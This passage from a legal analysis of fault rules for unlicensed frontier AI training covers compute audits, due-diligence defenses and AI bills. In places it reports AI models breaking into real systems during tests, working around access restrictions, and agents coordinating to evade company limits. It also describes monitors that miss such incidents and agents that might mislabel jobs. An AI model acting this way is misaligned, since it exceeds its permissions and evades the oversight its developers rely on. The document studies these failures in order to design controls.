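The auditors can also compare the chip-hours on the bill with those in the ledger, and trace the difference to particular jobs and people. Some difference is normal because chips break down or sit idle. The firm can use the threshold to work out how much is too much. At 40% of peak speed, one of its chips performs 1.44 x 10^18 operations an hour. When the model's recorded total is 9.6 x 10^25, another 2.8 million chip-hours would take it to the threshold of 10^26, and 30,000 chips would use that many in less than four days. The auditors should therefore investigate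 any gap well before it reaches 2.8 million chip-hours, which is far less than the roughly 25 million that the example firm's uncounted generation took.

Auditors can also try to start a large run without approval. They can submit a dummy job that declares a large size but does no work, so the test does not use up the firm's remaining compute. They should also try splitting the run. Suppose the firm requires approval for any job above 10^24 FLOP. Five jobs of 0.9 x 10^24 FLOP would need no approval, but together they would take a model from 9.6 x 10^25 to 1.005 x 10^26 FLOP. The firm can prevent this only if its software adds up the compute used by all jobs on the same model.

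Auditors should also repeat each test that previously exposed a problem. An engineer may have marked the problem as solved after repairing the meter on only one cluster, or a later software update may have undone the repair.

### When managers ignore a finding

Suppose internal auditors tell the head of training in March that the compute meter omits text generation. She agrees but schedules the repair for after the launch and lets the run continue. In May the model's training compute passes 10^26 FLOP.

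The audit report would probably defeat both forms of the defense. The firm could not claim that it reasonably believed the meter's figure, because its own auditors had explained why the figure was wrong. It would also struggle to show that it had taken all reasonable steps, since for two months it could have estimated the missing generation by hand. If the offense required mens rea, prosecutors might even use the report to prove recklessness.

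The firm might argue that the report never reached its directing mind. It would then have to explain why a warning about a criminal offense stopped with one manager, which would suggest a poor reporting system.

Not every unresolved finding should matter this much. Auditors at a large company raise many problems, and most would have no connection with the offense. The firm might also have had a good reason to postpone the repair if it used a substitute in the meantime, such as a weekly estimate based on chip-hours. If the report arrived only after the model crossed the threshold, it could not show that the firm had been careless before then, though any further training would be hard to excuse.

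A firm that skipped audits to avoid producing a damaging report would have little evidence that it had made sure its compliance system worked.

### Anthropic's controls in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic published detailed accounts of failures in its own controls. None concerned licensing or a compute threshold, but they are useful evidence of how well controls work at a leading AI developer.

In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three of the incidents. That search missed a group of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts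 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and found the fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

A compute audit could fail in the same way if the auditors looked only at the clusters where they expected to find training. A developer trying to prove effective monitoring would also struggle to explain a delay of about seven months. The example firm's chips could perform about 6.2 x 10^25 operations in 60 days, and could take its model from 9.6 x 10^25 to the threshold in four. The comparison is a little unfair, since one bad test among thousands of transcripts is much harder to notice than 30,000 busy chips. A search as wide as Anthropic's second one would help the developer more, because a company can search on that scale only if it has kept its records.

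Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behavior. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. That is a strong correction, but a firm charged over the earlier event could not rely on it for its defense.

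Controls can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter, that it had not noticed earlier. The example firm's faulty meter is a similar failure. The firm could have caught it by regularly running a small job of each kind with a known amount of compute and checking the meter's reading against that amount.

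Anthropic's outside reviews show how much reviewers' conclusions depend on what they can see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess, in this review for METR, was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

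A company could truthfully tell a court that outside experts agreed the risk was low, but this would be weak evidence that its controls worked. Similarly, a developer might stay under the compute threshold for years because its models were small, and learn only on its first large run that its meter was faulty.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, published in November. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence could help other developers.

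Anthropic also considers compute information commercially sensitive, so a compute auditor would have to examine the logs in private. If the developer later relied on the audit in court, the judge would probably need to see the evidence behind it, under seal if necessary, because a heavily redacted report would be hard to test.

### A contractor, a cloud customer and an AI agent

Suppose the example firm pretrains its model with 9.0 x 10^25 FLOP and hires a contractor to do the reinforcement learning with at most 0.6 x 10^25. The contractor counts only the updates, so it reports 0.6 x 10^25 when it has used 1.5 x 10^25. The total is again 1.05 x 10^26.

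If a court decided that the firm had "trained" the model through its contractor, the firm would have to prove that it chose and supervised the contractor carefully. A Canadian court would probably consider the *Greater Sudbury* factors: control, expertise, checks before the contract and monitoring afterwards. Unlike the city in that case, an AI developer usually understands the work it contracts out, so it would have less excuse for leaving the count to the contractor.

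The contract should list the operations that count toward the limit, require the contractor to report chip-hours as well as FLOP, and let the developer stop the work. The developer would have to read the reports and compare the two figures. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its open internet connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. A developer and its contractor could similarly misunderstand each other about whether generation counts toward the limit. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. To prove due diligence, a developer would need such requirements in place before the contractor's first job.

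A cloud company that rents chips to a developer would need the defense only if the statute also covered those who "permit" unlicensed training. With chips like the example firm's running at 40% of peak speed, a model would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 69 million chip-hours. A careful provider might ask for a license or a signed explanation once a customer had used a tenth of that, and investigate if the answer did not fit the customer's usage. If a customer split its training among three providers and lied to each, every provider would see about 23 million chip-hours and ask, but none could detect the lie from its own records. A court would probably not expect a provider to discover a convincing lie.

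An AI agent might also start the job that takes a model over the threshold. No court has decided who commits the offense in that case, but a court would probably hold that the firm did the training, because it gave the agent access to the chips and could have stopped the job. The agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it, and the firm probably could not blame it as "another person" under the British statutes. The firm would do better to argue that the agent was equipment that failed in an unexpected way, much as hidden defects caused the fuel leak from the *Marathassa*.

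The argument would succeed only if the firm could not reasonably have foreseen the failure. After Anthropic's 2026 reports, a developer would find it hard to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to work around a restriction.

Telling an agent to stay under a compute limit is no better than giving employees a written policy. Anthropic told Claude in its test instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. The firm should enforce the limit in software that the agent cannot change, and apply one limit to all its agents together. If 100 agents are each allowed 10^23 FLOP, together they can use 10^25, which is more than the example firm could use after pretraining and still keep a margin below the threshold.

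The firm also should not rely on the agent's own description of a job. Anthropic's tests of new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event showed that they would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. An agent could similarly mislabel text generation for training as ordinary customer use. The chip-hours would still appear on the bill, so the auditors should compare the agent's labels with the bill and the job's actual output. If the agent got past well-tested limits in a way nobody could reasonably have predicted, the firm's defense would have a good chance of succeeding.

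The table lists evidence a developer might offer and how a prosecutor might attack it. Both are predictions based on other kinds of regulatory cases.

| Developer's claim | Useful evidence | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The program existed before the offense | Dated procedures, staff training records and board minutes | The firm adopted the program after discovering the problem |
| It addressed unlicensed training | A risk assessment covering generation, merged models and rented chips | The firm had only a general safety or ethics policy |
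| Compliance staff could stop a run | A record of a paused run, or a successful drill | The head of training could overrule them |
| The compute ledger was complete | Samples drawn from job schedulers and bills, weighted by chip-hours | Auditors sampled only jobs already in the ledger |
| Nobody could start an unapproved run | Records of test jobs that the software blocked | Auditors never tried splitting a large run into small jobs |
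| Managers fixed known problems | A repeat of the original test after each repair | An engineer marked the problem as solved and nobody checked |
| An outsider confirmed the controls | The full report, its scope and the auditor's terms of access | The auditor saw only the company's own account |
| The firm supervised its contractor | An agreed counting method, usage reports and notes of checks | The firm accepted the contractor's total without checking it |
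| The firm controlled its AI agents | A shared compute limit that agents could not change | The limit appeared only in the agents' instructions |

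## Whether AI licensing laws should adopt the category

Canada's government once chose the rule from *Sault Ste. Marie* for an AI bill. In June 2022 it introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. AIDA would not have required a license for training, but it would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of their systems, monitor the results, keep records and report serious harm. A company that broke these duties could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, but nobody could have gone to prison. Under section 30(4), defendants would not have been guilty if they established that they had exercised due diligence to prevent the offense.

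Sections 38 to 40 dealt with more serious conduct. They would have made it a crime to build an AI system with personal information that the builder knew or believed had been obtained illegally, or to release a system with intent to defraud the public. It would also have been a crime to release a system knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that risk, if the harm then occurred. Individuals would have faced up to five years less a day in prison, and the prosecution would have had to prove a guilty mind.

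AIDA lapsed in January 2025, when the end of a parliamentary session cancelled all unfinished bills, so no court ever applied section 30(4). The bill is also a less exact precedent than it looks, because most of its duties were to take precautions. Proof that a company had broken one would already have been good evidence of carelessness, so the defense would have made little difference. Unlicensed training is different because a careful company can do it by accident.

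### Fault rules in other AI laws and bills

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". This standard covers careless companies, as the Canadian rule does, but the regulator must show that they were careless.

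California's Senate Bill 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For most violations, neither state has to show fault. But California excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, which is close to Dickson's defense of reasonable mistake.

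A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, is harsher. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The penalty clause does not mention fault and sets no maximum. A developer that deployed a system for 60 days because it reasonably but wrongly believed the system was exempt would owe at least $60 million, the same minimum as a developer that deliberately broke the law for the same period.

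Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the bill would stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had staff and rules. Companies that build or sell such systems would then need a charter from the department. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means dissolving them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary, objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

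On that account, a developer that was merely careless would be innocent. In the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". In Britain, a food truck owner who sells unsafe food is guilty unless she proves due diligence. The bill's fault rule is more lenient than this, although its sentences are far heavier than any in food law.

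In Britain, the nonprofit ControlAI drafted a comparable bill, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support Sobel's bill but is considering narrower measures.

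The draft in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is still worth studying because it has several levels of fault. An individual who develops superintelligence intentionally or with "reckless disregard" faces up to life in prison. A developer that fails "without reasonable excuse" to take precautions prescribed by a minister faces only a fine. English courts usually interpret "without reasonable excuse" as placing only an evidential burden on the defendant. Chip suppliers and cloud companies that fail to keep the required customer records face a civil penalty.

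The draft does not clearly separate the upper two levels. It defines reckless disregard to include failing to give "due consideration" to a substantial risk when a reasonable person would have done so, which lawyers would normally call negligence. Failing to take a prescribed precaution also establishes reckless disregard if the failure is connected to the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary. So if a developer's data filter breaks, the failure might be a fine-only offense or the first step toward a life sentence for its managers.

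| Law or bill | What the government must show about fault | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA, breach of regulatory duties (lapsed) | Nothing, but the defendant could prove due diligence | C$10 million or 3% of revenue |
| AIDA, serious offenses (lapsed) | Mainly knowledge, recklessness or intent | Five years less a day in prison; C$25 million or 5% of revenue for companies |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
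| California SB 53 | Nothing, for most violations | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing, for most violations | $3 million for a repeated violation |
| S. 2938 (bill) | Nothing | None stated; at least $1 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Intent or recklessness | 20 years in prison; dissolution |
| ControlAI's draft, developing superintelligence | Intent or reckless disregard | Life in prison; £18 million or 10% of turnover for companies |
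| ControlAI's draft, missing a precaution | Nothing, unless the defendant raises a reasonable excuse | A fine that the minister would set |

ControlAI's draft and AIDA have very different aims, but both reserve prison for offenses with a mental element and use fines for breaches of regulatory duties. Only AIDA requires the defendant to prove its diligence.

The case for doing the same with unlicensed training adapts Dickson's reasoning and rests on five premises:

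1. Training a frontier model without a license is dangerous whatever the developer intended.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence about its own care.
3. The law should not punish a developer that did nothing wrong.
4. Courts can judge whether a developer was careful.
5. The penalty is in proportion to the fault.

Politicians, lawyers and judges have defended parts of this. Any objection or reply below without a named source is an inference from other regulated industries.

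### The act is dangerous whatever the intent

Sen. Bernie Sanders argues in a press release that AI companies are losing control of what they build. He gives the example of more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. According to the release, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Nobody at the company could have had a guilty mind about the breach during that time, but the agents were just as dangerous. An offense that required knowledge would not cover this kind of danger.

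But the premise may justify a stricter rule than strict liability with a due-diligence defense. Sobel told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under human control. If he is right, even a careful developer could cause a catastrophe. ControlAI's draft partly reflects this reasoning. Under it, a court deciding whether a developer was reckless must give credit only for extra precautions designed to avoid creating a superintelligent system, not for those designed to manage one. Someone who agrees with Sobel might reasonably want absolute liability for unlicensed training, or an outright ban.

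Absolute liability would add very little safety. Firms that are already careful would respond only by staying further below the threshold. Suppose they stopped at 9.0 x 10^25 FLOP instead of 9.5 x 10^25. Since the 10^26 threshold is a crude proxy for danger, a model trained with 5% less compute is hardly any safer. If legislators think models trained with 9.5 x 10^25 FLOP are too dangerous to go unlicensed, they can lower the threshold, which would also bind careless firms.

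The objection does show that a conviction should not be the only way to deal with a dangerous model. ControlAI's draft orders the forfeiture of model weights after a conviction. If a licensing law combined this with a due-diligence defense, a careful firm could be acquitted and keep a model that no regulator had checked. AIDA's approach was better. According to the Library of Parliament, a minister with reasonable grounds to believe that a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm could order an organization to stop using it. No finding of fault was necessary. A licensing law could similarly let the regulator freeze any model trained without a license until it had completed the review that should have come before training.

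### The developer holds the evidence

Dickson relied on this premise, and a developer's control of its own logs makes it plausible for AI. It could become less true under ControlAI's draft, which would require chip suppliers and cloud companies designated by a minister to record who received their computing capacity, how much, and, as far as they knew, for what purpose. They would also have to report any customer they suspected of an offense. A regulator with those records would often learn of an unlicensed run before the developer's lawyers did.

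However, the registers would mostly help to prove the prohibited act. They could show the example firm's extra weeks of computing, but not whether anyone at the firm had noticed the gap or what that person did next, and the defense depends on those facts.

The EU instead lets the Commission demand documents from a provider and access to its model, and fine a provider that refuses or supplies misleading information. A regulator that can compel such evidence has less need to shift the burden of proof. But compelled evidence raises difficulties in criminal cases, particularly those against individuals, who have a right not to incriminate themselves.

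Requiring developers to prove they took care gives them a reason to produce impressive documents, whether or not anyone acts on them. Regulators of British hospitals have complained about this. The alternatives do not avoid the problem. Senate Bill 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to follow its own published safety framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible. A due-diligence defense at least encourages developers to do more, because one with a thin program would have little to show the court. The defense works only if judges insist on evidence that somebody tested the controls, as Canadian judges usually have.

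### Blameless developers should not be punished

This premise is much stronger for people than for companies. A company has no conscience and cannot go to prison, its shareholders pay the fine, and it chose to train frontier models. A supporter of absolute liability could argue that a fine on a careful developer is a cost of doing hazardous business, like an insurance premium.

That answer is fair for a modest fine, but it becomes less convincing as the consequences grow. The corporate death penalty in the American bill would cost thousands of employees their jobs, most of whom would have had no part in counting compute. Even without such a penalty, a criminal conviction could exclude a developer from government contracts or alarm its lenders. If a conviction leads only to a fine, there is little reason to make the conduct a crime.

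Supporters of a mens rea rule would say that an engineer who forgets to count some operations is careless but does not belong in the same category as a fraudster. That is a good argument against imprisoning careless people, but a much weaker one against fining a careless company. AIDA's two levels of offense allow for both points.

Legislators also have to decide who inside the company counts as blameless. ControlAI's draft treats anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offense as having committed it too, which could include the engineer who wrote the faulty meter. The draft gives individuals a defense that depends partly on whether they could reasonably have known what they were taking part in, but the engineer would still face a criminal trial because of a software bug. A licensing law would do better to apply strict liability only to the company, and to make individuals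 criminally liable only if they acted knowingly or recklessly.

### Courts can judge care

When judges assessed the care taken by refineries, shipowners and builders, they could rely on many comparable businesses and on inspectors, engineers and trade associations independent of the parties. Frontier AI has only a few developers. If one of them is on trial, the standard of a reasonable developer would have to come largely from its competitors. Most expert witnesses would have worked for at least one of these companies, so the companies could end up setting the legal standard for themselves.

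The standards are also new. Out-Law reports that a British legal taskforce expects the meaning of "reasonable skill and care" to evolve as AI does. Laura Gallagher of the law firm Pinsent Masons says detailed guidance and professional standards are beginning to emerge, but her examples are lawyers and surveyors, who use AI rather than train frontier models.

Canadian courts have never treated industry practice as conclusive, as the whelk fisherman Rideout learned. Developers therefore can't excuse themselves just by pointing to each other's practices, but that rule doesn't tell a judge which precautions to require. ControlAI's draft suggests how a regulator could specify them. It would require the minister to prescribe specific precautions and lay before Parliament an assessment explaining which threats they address, how each is supposed to work, and why the set is adequate but not excessive.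 The minister would have to review that assessment at least every six months.

The draft applies this to precautions against dangerous abilities, about which experts disagree a great deal. Applying it to counting compute would be easier. A regulator could specify which operations to count, an acceptable margin of error, and how often the developer must compare its count with the hours its chips ran. A judge could then use the regulator's standard as a starting point, rather than one written by a developer.

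A developer might do everything on a list like this and nothing more, ignoring a problem the regulator had not thought of, such as a new training method that the official formula undercounts. The statute could say that following the list is evidence of care but not conclusive. This would make the law a little less certain, and developers would probably object, but otherwise the standard would go out of date whenever training methods changed.

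Small developers complain that independent audits and duplicate meters cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. How much this matters depends on the threshold. If chips like the example firm's rent for $2 an hour and run at 40% of their peak speed, training with 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, and a $1 million compliance program would add less than 1%. At the 10^25 threshold in the American bill, training costs about $14 million and the same program would add about 7%, a noticeable expense for a startup.

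ControlAI's draft compares a developer with a reasonable person who has the same "knowledge, expertise, and resources". Taking resources into account would let a poorly funded developer take less care over an equally dangerous model. A small developer that can't afford to count its training compute accurately can take care more cheaply by staying well below the threshold. The hardship is greater for a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, and a rule like the one for shops in British food law would help it without lowering the standard for everybody else.

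### The penalty fits the fault

Even a convincing case for strict liability does little to settle how severe the penalty should be. The American bill's penalties are too harsh, and the state laws' are too lenient. Twenty years in prison is far too much for carelessness, which may be why the American bill requires at least recklessness. Courts would also be reluctant to make defendants facing that sentence prove their innocence.

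Small fines have the opposite problem, because a developer that cared only about money would skip the license and pay the fine. At $2 an hour each, the example firm's 30,000 chips cost about $1.44 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals about 17 hours of chip time. If a license took 30 days to obtain and the chips stood idle, waiting would cost the firm about $43 million. The firm could probably reduce that loss by finding other work for some of the chips, but waiting would still cost more than the fine.

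Fines based on revenue, like those in AIDA and the EU's AI Act, fit better. A 3% fine exceeds $43 million once a company's revenue passes about $1.4 billion. For a startup with large investments and almost no revenue, the maximum would be the fixed alternative of C$10 million or €15 million, and either might be too low. A licensing law could instead base the maximum fine on the cost of the training run. Courts could then fine a deliberate evader much more than the run cost, and a firm whose only failing was one missed check much less.

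### Five firms under three rules

Suppose five firms each train a model with 1.05 x 10^26 FLOP and no license:

- The **evader** knows its total and decides that applying would take too long.
- The **careless firm** trusts a meter that leaves out generation, and nobody asks what the meter counts.
- The **careful firm** compares its meter with its chip-hours and hires an outsider to test both. A hidden defect in the chips' own counters makes both figures too low, and no reasonable test would have found it.
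- The **misreading firm** counts correctly but follows legal advice that generation does not count as training.
- The **deceived firm** hires an experienced contractor and checks its usage reports against its invoices. The contractor has forged both.

| Firm | Mens rea | Strict liability | Absolute liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evader | Guilty, if the prosecution can prove that it knew | Guilty | Guilty |
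| Careless firm | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Careful firm | Not guilty | Not guilty, if it can prove its care | Guilty |
| Misreading firm | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Deceived firm | Not guilty | Not guilty, if it can prove that it chose and checked the contractor carefully | Guilty, if the contractor's training counts as its own |

The mens rea rule lets careless firms escape conviction, and it makes it easier for deliberate evaders to escape too. An evader that keeps no records and blames a faulty meter looks much like a careless firm, and the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was not merely careless. Under strict liability, pretending to be careless would not help the evader, because carelessness is no defense.

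Under absolute liability, a firm that trains a frontier model without a license is guilty even if it was careful or was deceived. A judge could give it a smaller fine, but it would have the same criminal record as a firm that deliberately evaded the licensing law.

None of the three rules helps the misreading firm, because its only mistake was about the law.

Strict liability sorts these firms best, but it would be less accurate in practice than the table suggests. The careful firm is acquitted only if it can prove what it did. If its outside tester has gone out of business and nobody kept the test results, a court may not be able to tell it from the careless firm. The deceived firm has the added problem that the contractor, which knows most about the forgery, has every reason not to help. Courts would therefore convict some blameless firms, which is easier to accept when the penalty is only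 a fine.

### Civil penalties without fault

A legislature could avoid the question by making unlicensed training a civil violation. The regulator would have to prove the training and the missing license, probably on the balance of probabilities. All five firms would owe a penalty, but nobody would have a criminal record or need a long trial about the quality of a compliance program. California and New York have already chosen civil penalties for their AI laws.

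For minor duties, a fixed penalty with no due-diligence defense is probably the better approach. If a developer files its compute forecast three weeks late, a fixed penalty is quicker and cheaper than an inquiry into its filing system. The penalty also gives the developer a reason to improve that system even if a court would have found it reasonable.

Large penalties bring back the problem Dickson described, since a careful firm would lose tens of millions of dollars for something it could not reasonably have prevented. Canada has faced a similar problem in farming, where a federal statute on agricultural penalties expressly rules out both due diligence and reasonable mistake as defenses. In *Doyon v. Canada* (2009), the Federal Court of Appeal criticized the scheme for borrowing the most punitive features of penal law while excluding useful defenses and lowering the standard of proof.

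Labeling a penalty civil does not always settle which protections apply. In *Guindon v. Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a tax penalty of more than half a million dollars was not criminal, so the constitutional rights of an accused person did not apply. The European Court of Human Rights looks more closely at a penalty's purpose and severity. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), it treated a €6 million competition fine as criminal under the right to a fair trial, although Italian law classed it as administrative. The court would probably treat a fine of 3% of a large developer's turnover the same way.

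Civil law can take fault into account. The EU's Act imposes no prison sentences but still requires negligence, and a civil statute could equally let the developer prove due diligence. The choice between civil and criminal law is therefore separate from the choice of fault rule. Criminal law adds public condemnation and, for the evader's executives, the threat of prison. A rich company might treat any civil penalty as a cost of doing business, but its executives would take the risk of prison more seriously.

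A licensing law could combine strict liability with offenses that require fault. A company that trained without a license would commit a strict liability offense, punishable by a fine. Individuals would face prison only if they knew that the training needed a license it did not have, or were reckless about it. Late reports and missing records would bring civil penalties regardless of fault.

If a licensing law also allowed a civil penalty for the unlicensed training itself, with no defense, a regulator would nearly always choose it over a prosecution that might fail because the firm was careful. Firms would then rarely be able to use the due-diligence defense. AIDA allowed both administrative penalties and prosecutions but left most details of the penalties to later regulations, so it never settled how the two would work together. Drafters could solve the problem by allowing the same defense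 in both proceedings, or by limiting the civil penalty to what the firm saved by not applying, such as the license fee and the cost of waiting. Under the second approach, a careful firm would give back an advantage it had not meant to take, and the regulator would have to prosecute, and face the defense, if it wanted to punish anyone.
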